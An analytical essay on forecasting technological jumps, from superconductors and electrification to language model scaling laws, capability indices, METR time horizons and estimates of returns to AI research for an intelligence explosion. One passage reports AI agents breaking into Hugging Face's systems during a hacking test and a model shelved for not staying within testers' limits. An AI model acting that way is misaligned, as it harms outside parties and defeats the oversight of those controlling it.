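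This took at most about five person-years, assuming both men worked on nothing else. According to the University of Zurich, they went through 80 compounds along the way. Luck also played a part. The physicist Paul Chu told the American Physical Society that the French group had already made the material but had not cooled it far enough to notice that it superconducts. Bednorz and Müller also failed to make exactly the compound they intended, which does not superconduct. They accidentally made a mixture containing another compound that does.

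AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts the 1986 discovery as 26 years of progress. A larger jump followed in 1987, when a related compound reached 93 kelvin. The record rose 58 kelvin in one year, which would have taken about 141 years at the average rate since 1911 of 0.41 kelvin a year. Laboratories around the world had joined the search by then, so the second jump took more than two people's work, though probably still far less than the Manhattan Project.

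Past returns would not have helped predict either step. Work on alloys between 1973 and 1986 had not raised the record, so the latest return on effort was zero. The average pace from 1911 to 1973 would have put the record at about 28 kelvin in 1987, less than a third of the true figure. The lack of progress helped convince Bednorz and Müller that alloys were a dead end, but they could not have learned from it that oxides would work, or how well.

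The new pace was just as misleading. By 1993 the record was above 130 kelvin, an average gain of about 14 kelvin a year since 1986. At that rate, room-temperature superconductors would have arrived by about 2005. Instead, the record for materials at ordinary pressure stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*.

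### From invention to wide use

Even if we could predict a jump perfectly, we would not know how long its effects would take to appear. A technology is invented, becomes useful, overtakes the old technology and comes into wide use, and these milestones can be decades apart. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and armies were using aircraft for scouting within about ten years. In 1919 an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic faster than ships could, but ships went on carrying most transatlantic passengers until the late 1950s.

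The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. Seventeen years later, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50 percent.

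David argued that factories had to change before electricity could help them much. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger savings came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But the old buildings still made money, so owners had little reason to abandon them until they wore out. Factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, and David linked around half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

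In 1899, a straight-line forecast based on electricity's gain of 5 percentage points in 17 years would have predicted about 150 more years to reach 50 percent. It took about 20. Early growth had been slow because engineers were still learning how to design for electricity and because power was expensive, and both of those changed.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average delay was more than a century for steam and motor ships and less than twenty years for personal computers. Records of first use are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred many dates from the shape of later growth in use.

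Newer technologies spread faster in their data. This trend is probably real, but its size is hard to judge because a technology invented in the 1970s could not have shown a hundred-year lag by the time of the study. They also measure the lag only until a country starts to use a technology, which may be long before most of its people do.

### Growth modes and lists of milestones

Some writers have looked for a pattern in the gaps between much larger milestones. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson argued that the world economy has passed through a few eras, each with its own steady growth rate. He estimated that output doubled roughly every 225,000 years in the hunting era, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years in the industrial era. By these figures, growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting,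 and about 60 times faster under industry than under farming.

If another era began with a speed-up in the same range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. In Hanson's pattern, output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era, or about eight doublings, which would take 120 years at the industrial rate. This suggests a start date for the next era of 2020 if we count from 1900, or 2070 if we count from 1950.

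Hanson called the evidence weak. There have been only two changes of era, and his figures for early output depend on guesses about how many people were alive. His series also does not measure effort, so it cannot show what made growth speed up. A new era does not have to begin with a sudden invention, either. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate in which Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, through many separate inventions, as farming and industry had.

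In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted 15 lists of major events, from the origin of life to modern inventions, and showed that the gaps between events shrink steadily as they approach the present. He concluded that progress as a whole is accelerating and that the next milestones will come faster still.

Critics such as the biologist PZ Myers reply that people remember recent events in more detail, so any list will be crowded near the end. For example, suppose someone picks one important event from about 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 90,000 years, 9,000, 900 and 90. This apparent acceleration comes entirely from how the person chose the events. A list made by the same rule in 1800 would have shown history accelerating towards 1800.

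Kurzweil defends his choice of milestones by noting that he took the lists from many compilers, including encyclopaedias. This means he did not pick convenient events himself, but the compilers all lived at about the same time and may have shared the same bias. The physicist Theodore Modis had gathered many such lists before Kurzweil did, and fitted them with an S-shaped curve that implied a coming slowdown. The milestones up to the present fit Modis's curve and Kurzweil's about equally well, so we cannot tell from them which one will hold.

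### The gap between average and superhuman AI

None of these records can directly give the time between AI that matches an average person and AI that surpasses the best, because bridges and explosives have no average-human level and the gaps in Kurzweil's lists separate quite different kinds of events. But the jumps do show that a machine could go from one level to the other in a single step. Chess programs took 27 to 36 years to go from average to best, so a jump equal to 36 years of progress would have been enough, which is less than AI Impacts defines as a large jump.

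A jump is much less likely at that particular stage than at some point in a technology's whole history. A commenter made this point about Sempere's 24 percent, which covers the whole history. If that history lasts a century, the crossing takes ten years and a jump is equally likely at any time, the chance of a jump during the crossing is about 2.4 percent. This is only an illustration. The chance may be lower because many people now work on AI, which by Grace's reasoning should make progress steadier, or higher because a single new idea could still matter as much as the switch from alloys to oxides did.

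The 1919 flight suggests another way the gap could be short. An AI system may improve for years at parts of a job and still be unable to do the whole job, just as early aeroplanes were fast but could not cross an ocean. When it can do the whole job, it may already be better at it than the average person, or even the best. A forecaster could look for this by tracking the parts separately, as Grace suggests someone could have done with rockets.

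The figures for electricity and for national adoption should not be used to estimate the gap, because they depend mainly on how quickly owners replace factories and countries take up new equipment. An AI system could go from average to superhuman at a task in a year, and businesses could still need another twenty years to reorganise around it.

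## Language model generations: does computing power predict the next gain?

Language models are neural networks that learn by predicting text. Companies plan them in advance, whereas nobody planned the jump in superconductors and few physicists foresaw the atomic bomb until shortly before it arrived. A developer decides before training how much computing power to use, and can test the method on small models first. Researchers also have a formula for how much models improve with more computing power. If any jump in AI can be predicted from the effort that earlier gains took, the step from one generation of language models to the next should be.

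### What scaling laws predict

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model reads text in small chunks called tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent.

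A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text it reads. Hoffmann and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and published the best-known version in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

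The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, took nearly as much computing power and was four times as large, but it was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives a loss of 1.99. If a developer used ten times Chinchilla's computing power and split the increase evenly between size and text, the loss would fall to about 1.87. Another tenfold increase would bring it to about 1.81. Each step removes about 29 percent of whatever loss remains above 1.69, so the gains shrink at a steady rate.

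OpenAI used a similar law to forecast the loss of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI's researchers trained smaller models by the same methods, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They fitted a curve of the form loss = aC^b + c, where C is computing power, and made their prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began. The prediction closely matched GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data.

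That forecast of the size of the gain is impressive because it used only earlier results and extrapolated across a factor of 10,000 in computing power. OpenAI had already bought the computing power and started the run, so it did not need to forecast the date.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the regularity has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warn that it could break down beyond the range anyone has tried. As an example of its limits as a business guide, they note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5, the large model it released in February 2025, even though the model's technical gains were in line with scaling laws.

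### From loss to skills

Users want a model that can write a working program or answer a medical question, and the loss doesn't directly measure whether it can. OpenAI had partial success in forecasting such skills for GPT-4. It predicted the pass rate on a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But OpenAI's GPT-4 report also describes a test called hindsight neglect, which checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this test until GPT-4 did very well.

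Researchers have argued since 2022 about how common such surprises are. That year, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On several tests, including arithmetic, scores stayed at or near chance as models grew, then rose steeply past some threshold. If skills appear this way, a forecaster who has tested only small models has no gain to extrapolate.

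Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the marker gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get about 3 percent of the sums right. At 80 percent accuracy per digit it will get about 33 percent right, and at 95 percent it will get about 77 percent. The model's accuracy per digit may have climbed smoothly, and a forecaster who measured it could have predicted the improvement.

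I think of this reply as only half a rescue for forecasting.

A person who needs a sum done correctly needs the whole answer to be right, so a small error in predicting a model's accuracy on each step becomes a large error in predicting how often it gets the whole answer right. If a model gets each step of a 20-step job right 90 percent of the time, it finishes 12 percent of jobs without a mistake. At 95 percent per step, it finishes 36 percent without a mistake.

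Loss alone isn't enough to predict what a model can do either. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues (2023), who found that models with almost the same loss can differ substantially in their capabilities. It also cites a 2025 finding that only a minority of scaling laws for practical tasks extrapolate reliably.

Several recent studies have measured how far such forecasts can be extrapolated. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less computing power to predict the pass rate of the one trained with the most, then compared the prediction with the result. On the benchmark it examined, the forecasts were useful if they included models trained with at least about one-hundredth of the target's computing power. Without such models, the errors grew and the fitted curve became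 unreliable. A developer can pay to train a model with one-hundredth of the target's computing power, but an outsider usually can't.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports smaller errors using a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped scaling law. The single formula did worse because, as models grew, scores rose steadily on some tasks, levelled off on others and fell on the rest. The neural network needs the model's earlier scores, so it is better suited to a training run in progress than to one that hasn't begun.

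Researchers still disagree about how best to predict test scores from computing power. Many first predict how much probability a model will give to the correct answer, then convert that into accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead proposes a law that predicts accuracy directly from the computing power used in training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper range of scores that models reach after further training, and examines whether that boundary is stable over time. It also notes that developers who train on material resembling a test can make past progress on that test look more predictable than it was.

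### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

A single test is a poor yardstick for several generations, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The ECI gets around this with item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, comes from educational testing and makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. The basic formula resembles the one for Elo ratings:

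expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

Suppose one benchmark is easy, another is hard, and a is 1 for both. An old model scores 73 percent on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, which puts it two units above, and 50 percent on the hard one, so its capability equals the hard benchmark's difficulty. The newest model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73 percent, so it is one unit better than the newer model and two better than the old one, although it and the old model never took the same benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together,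 with a margin of error for each, and then rescales the results.

Scores on the index have sizeable margins of error. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a 90 percent interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Recent leading models have intervals of about three points either side. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds results, so old scores can change.

### A forecast from computing power

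Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each natural-log unit of training computing power, which is 15 points for every tenfold increase. They cite estimates that training computing power has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 and that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3 times a year. If a gain in efficiency is worth as much as the same gain in computing power, the two multiply to give effective compute, and the forecast is simple arithmetic:

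1. Effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 to 5 × 3 = 15 a year.
2. The natural logarithms of 12 and 15 are about 2.5 and 2.7.
3. Multiplying by 6.5 gives 16 to 18 points a year.

Epoch observed a gain of 14 points a year from September 2024 to the summer of 2026, and its earlier analysis, with data to December 2025, gave about 15. The forecast is therefore close but slightly high. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious figure of tenfold growth in effective compute each year, which would give 15 points.

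This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The slope of 6.5 comes from a line fitted to Epoch's data on models and their computing power, and those models overlap with the ones used to calculate the 14 points a year. The forecast may also count efficiency twice. Newer models tend to have both more computing power and better methods, so unless the calculation separates the two, the slope will already include some of the benefit of better methods, which the forecast then adds again.

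The inputs are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues note that little information exists on the computing power used to train models since 2024, so the growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year is partly an assumption for those years. The same calculation would give 21 to 22 points a year if it used the faster efficiency growth of 6 times a year estimated in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

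A fairer test is to predict later records using only what was known in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. The table compares the forecast from computing power with two straight-line forecasts that leave out effort. One line runs through the scores of o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5, and the other through those of o1 (December 2024) and GPT-5.

| Date | Leading model | ECI | Forecast from computing power | Line from o1-mini | Line from o1 |
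|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 164 to 165 | 162 | 160 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 167 to 169 | 166 | 162 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 170 to 172 | 169 | 164 |

The forecast from computing power did well, but until November the better of the two lines did well too. Moving the start of the line by three months changed its forecast by up to five points. The test also isn't completely fair, because it uses scores that Epoch has since refitted, and Cunningham and colleagues published their slope only in September 2026.

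Only the November score came after that publication. It is from Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's scores, and is seven points above GPT-6 Astra's score from about two months earlier. The formula would have predicted a gain of about three points. The difference could be due to a real acceleration, a change in the fit or ordinary error, and one score isn't enough to determine which.

### Why single steps don't follow the formula

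The formula does much worse over some shorter periods. Between March 2023 and June 2024, the record rose only from GPT-4's 126.2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0, or about 3 points a year. Growth of 16 to 18 points a year would have added more than 20 points. The rise may have been small because the leading models of those months used little more computing power than GPT-4, but their developers did not publish the figures.

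Extrapolating that slow pace would have given a score of about 131.5 by December 2024, but o1 reached 142.7. The rise of 12.7 points in six months would have taken more than four years at the earlier rate. By AI Impacts' method, o1 was less than four years ahead of the trend. That is well short of the ten-year jumps in AI Impacts' list, but it is still a very large forecasting error for anyone planning a year ahead.

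GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show the same problem within one company. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote when GPT-4.5 came out that each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers had meant roughly ten times as much pretraining. Ten times the computing power should have added 15 points to GPT-4's score, and almost two years of better methods another 14. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, only 11 points more than GPT-4.

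GPT-5 followed five months later and scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published how much computing power either model used, but Epoch estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less. Even if the two had used the same amount, the formula would have predicted a gain of only about 3 points, from five months of efficiency growth. That is about a quarter of the actual gain, whereas the formula had overestimated the previous gain by a factor of about two and a half.

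### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

The models that broke the pattern were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This training uses computing power, but a scaling law fitted to pretraining doesn't describe how much that computing power will improve the model. Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

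The Chinese company DeepSeek provides an unusually clear example because it published its costs. It built its reasoning model R1 from the same base as its earlier model V3. Training V3 cost about $5.6 million by the company's accounting, and the additional training for R1 cost about $294,000, or 5 percent more. At 6.5 points per log unit, 5 percent more computing power should add a third of a point to the ECI, but R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 (139.7 versus 133.1). The true return was lower than this comparison suggests, because the costs leave out failed experiments and R1 also does more computing for each answer, but no plausible correction would reduce the return on 5 percent more computing power to a third of a point.

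A new kind of effort can have a very high return at first because developers have spent so little on it. If reinforcement learning costs 5 percent as much as pretraining, a developer can double it four times while raising the total training bill by only about 70 percent. By then it costs nearly as much as pretraining, so each further doubling is expensive. A forecaster who applied R1's return on money to the next model would therefore probably overestimate the gain, just as one who applied the old return on pretraining would have underestimated R1.

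Reasoning models also make it harder to say how much effort went into a result, because using more computing power after training has finished can improve the answers. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports o1's results on a difficult mathematics exam for American school students. The same trained model solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, 83 percent when the researchers took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93 percent when they used a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts.

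Some of this extra effort appears in the ECI. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computing power for each answer. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.8 to 3.0 points higher than the standard versions released on the same days. At 14 points a year, that is about six to eleven weeks of progress.

The amounts can be much larger when many copies of a model work together. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days, about nine times as long. But 1,000 agents working for 30 hours do more than three years of continuous work in total. Without knowing how many agents worked on the earlier attempt, we can't tell how much of the speedup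 came from a better model.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are easier to picture than ECI points. To estimate them, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to how long the tasks took people.

Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks language models could complete with a 50 percent success rate grew from a few seconds in 2019 to about two and a half hours in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. At an 80 percent success rate, the length in 2025 was only 20 to 30 minutes. Models that completed half of the tasks lasting two and a half hours completed fewer than a quarter of those lasting four hours.

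The trend has since become steeper, but estimates differ on how much. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A correction in March cut the horizons of some recent models by up to 20 percent. Later estimates from the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic were close to four months.

These differences greatly affect the predicted dates. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings away.

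| Doubling time | When the horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|
| 7 months | April 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 |
| 89 days | January 2027 |

The ECI somewhat supports the middle estimate. At 5 points per doubling, the rate in Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. But the two measures are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

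METR may not be able to settle the question with its present tests. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Forecasters could still extend the trend beyond that point, but had no reliable measurements to check their forecasts against.

Computing power also grew during this period, so the trend alone can't show how much of the gain came from better software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that efficiency across the whole training process grew 3.5 times a year. If training computing power grew 4 to 5 times a year and doubling either had the same effect, software would account for about 44 to 47 percent of the growth in effective compute.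 This share is calculated from their growth rate and would change with a different estimate for either input.

The share matters most if spending on computing power slows down. Suppose that training computing power starts to grow only twofold each year. If efficiency keeps growing threefold, the ECI formula gives about 12 points a year instead of 16 to 18. But researchers need computing power to test new methods, so efficiency might slow down too. If it slowed in the same proportion, the forecast would be about 8 points a year. (How far research on AI depends on computing power is a question in its own right.)

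### The gaps between releases

New generations do not arrive at regular intervals. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the ECI rose by 24 points. If the next generation had repeated that step, GPT-6 would have come out in January 2028 with a score of about 174. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, 16 months earlier, and scored 167, 7 points lower. A forecast of the rate of improvement would have been much more accurate than a forecast of the next model, because OpenAI decides which improvement gets a new number.

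Smaller steps are no more regular. Thirteen reasoning models each set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. The gaps between records ranged from 16 to 104 days, and the gains from 0.3 to 6.0 points. Developers can also use an improvement to lower the price instead of raising the score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was only slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon but cost about 17 percent less per task.

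Over several years, the main question is whether companies will keep paying for larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues judge that by 2030 chip production could supply 100,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, while present growth would require only 10,000 times. They also expect there to be enough electricity until then, but they are unsure whether investment will continue.

Safety problems also changed the schedule in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and, according to its post *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in the same month that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September,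 OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits its testers set.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 20 November, so its customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points on the ECI, less than the margin of error on a single model's score. A forecast that GPT-6.1 Astra would come out in October was wrong, but the delay would barely affect a forecast for 2028.

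## AI research: how much efficiency each doubling of effort has bought

The forecasts of language model scores assumed that algorithmic efficiency would keep growing about threefold a year. That growth depends on researchers finding better network designs, training methods and data, and the leading companies have put more people and computing power into this work every year. We can therefore treat AI research as an industry that turns research effort into algorithmic efficiency, and try to measure its return, r.

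Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019, when the model was released, and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency. The number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research effort, r, was about 1 if effort also doubled nine and a half times over that period, or about 1.9 if it doubled only five times.

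### Deriving r

The derivation starts from Jones's law of motion, with A for efficiency and E for the research effort made each year:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

1. Take the natural logarithm of both sides. The logarithm of the growth rate equals ln θ − β ln A + λ ln E.
2. Work out how fast each term changes. The constant ln θ does not change. Each year ln A rises by the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, and ln E rises by the growth rate of effort, g_E. The logarithm of the growth rate therefore changes by λ × g_E − β × g_A each year.
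3. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, that change is zero, so λ × g_E = β × g_A.
4. Divide both sides by β × g_E. The result is g_A / g_E = λ/β, which is r.

The law uses each year's effort, while r is based on doublings of all effort so far. When effort grows steadily, the yearly and total amounts grow at the same rate, so either gives the same answer.

Step 3 fails if companies suddenly start hiring faster. Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5, so that r is 1, and that effort and efficiency have each been growing at a rate of 0.5 a year. Effort then starts to grow at 1.0 a year. By step 2, the growth rate of efficiency rises gradually from 0.5, initially by 25 percent a year. Dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's would therefore give 0.5 just after the change, 0.73 after two years and 0.88 after four, although r is still 1. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown rapidly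 since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so recent ratios may be too low.

### Two calculations

Both of the latest estimates use growth rates in natural logarithms, in which a threefold rise is ln 3, or about 1.10.

Cunningham and colleagues take the growth of efficiency from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level falls by about two-thirds each year. They measure effort by combining researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that help with the research. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, on the theory that a company moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same progress. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of spending, a 1 percent increase in computing power raises total effort by two-thirds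 of a percent.

Staff at the leading companies grew by two to three times a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by about 3.3 times. Cunningham and colleagues settle on threefold growth for effort as a whole:

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

They call this calibration very rough. It gives almost no weight to the AI systems that help with research, because nobody outside the companies knows what those systems cost. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that use had averaged even 5 percent of research spending, effort would have grown about 37 percent faster over those months than the calculation assumes, and r would fall to 0.73 unless efficiency had also grown faster.

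Tadepalli, whose paper came out in October 2026, counts only staff as effort. For output, he is mainly interested in how cheaply a finished model can do a task, since that determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips could run. He combines four estimates:

| What the estimate measures | Growth of efficiency per year | Natural logarithm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run an open model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times | 1.17 | 1/2 |
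| Computing power to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7 times | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Computing power to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5 times | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| The part of language model progress that is the same at every scale | 1.1 times | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92. Staff at the leading companies grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4 times a year, so:

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

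Efficiency doubled 1.33 times a year while staff doubled 1.24 times. The 95 percent interval for r runs from 0.45 to 2.52. This is probably too narrow, because Tadepalli averages the margins of error of the four estimates without adding anything for the disagreement between them. If the lowest estimate were right, r would be about 0.10, far below the interval.

The uncertainty in r matters for a forecast only if staff growth changes. If staff grew by 50 percent a year instead of 140 percent, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 1.5 times a year with an r of 1.07, and at 1.2 or 2.8 times a year at the two ends of Tadepalli's interval.

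### Published estimates

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of papers published each year as a stand-in for the number of researchers. They counted papers in OpenAlex, a research database, that were in deep learning and in either language processing or computer vision. Because they had only an average growth rate for output, not yearly measurements, they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of plausible values and narrows it to those that fit the data.

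Tadepalli also lists two estimates from the research group Forethought. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson divided growth in efficiency in several fields by growth in inputs and gave a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a value of 1.2, from computer vision, for the simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

| Estimate | Data | Method | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
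| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Counts of papers | Bayesian fit | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Counts of papers | Bayesian fit | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | Ratio of growth rates | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Estimate chosen for a simulation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Four efficiency estimates, company staff | Ratio of growth rates | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
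| Cunningham and colleagues | Language model training, staff and chips | Ratio of growth rates | 1 | none given |

Most of these central values are at or a little above 1, and Stockfish's 0.83 is consistent with 1 given its margin of error. The value 1 matters because it is the threshold above which progress would speed up rather than fade if AI systems supplied the research effort themselves. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude that diminishing returns would probably not stop such an acceleration. They rely on Ho and Whitfill's central values, which lie between 1.2 and 1.9 across three fields, and acknowledge that the data are limited.

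The estimates share sources, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues on training efficiency provides the whole numerator in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate and a sixth of the numerator in Tadepalli's. Ho and Whitfill made a second calculation for language models, using a similar efficiency figure of 1.1 but replacing the counts of papers with OpenAI's staff and computing power. Those inputs grew at a combined rate of about 1.15, which gives an r of 0.96. Switching from papers to company data halves the result, even when the same researchers study the same field.

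### How fast efficiency has grown

Estimates of efficiency growth vary even more than estimates of r. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates for language models that range from 1.5× a year for small-scale pretraining to 10× a year for the whole training process. The highest comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An estimate for pretraining leaves out reinforcement learning and other later training. If those methods made efficiency grow faster after 2023, an average over the previous decade will be too low for the present. Researchers can also reach the same performance with less computing power by cleaning up the training data, and the usual estimates include this gain in algorithmic progress.

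Prices are easier to observe than computing power, but they reflect more than efficiency. The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Some of this fall comes from cheaper hardware and from changes in what companies choose to charge. Developers can also train a small model for longer, or train it to imitate a large one, to make it cheap to run. That moves some of the cost from running the model to training it, so the fall in price overstates the gain in efficiency. After removing the effect of hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms, but they had only a few open models and less than two years of data.

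The record for GPT-2 is a rough check on the middle of the range. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. Seven years at that pace is ten halvings, or a factor of 1,024. The actual factor for GPT-2 was 700, so the forecast was off by a small factor of 1.5, although only the last three of those years fall after the period the data covers. The forecast also did not require a figure for research effort.

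### Counting the effort

A company's headcount is easy to find, but it includes salespeople and lawyers, so it may grow faster or slower than the research staff. It also leaves out contributions from elsewhere, which in OpenAI's case include nearly all university research. Counts of papers on language leave out contributions from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some layers of a neural network, which are common in language models but owe a great deal to research on computer vision.

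University research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. But many academic ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models. If so, counting them in full would make r too high. Tadepalli says that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 percent a year. The table shows r for different combinations of efficiency growth and effort growth.

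| Growth of efficiency per year | Staff across the sector (1.23 times a year) | Staff at leading companies (2.4 times) | OpenAI's staff and computing power (3.2 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 11.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Some of these combinations are less sensible than others. For example, the slowest efficiency figure applies to small training runs, while OpenAI's inputs mostly go into large ones. But a researcher could defend values of r from about 0.5 to 5 without using an obviously wrong figure.

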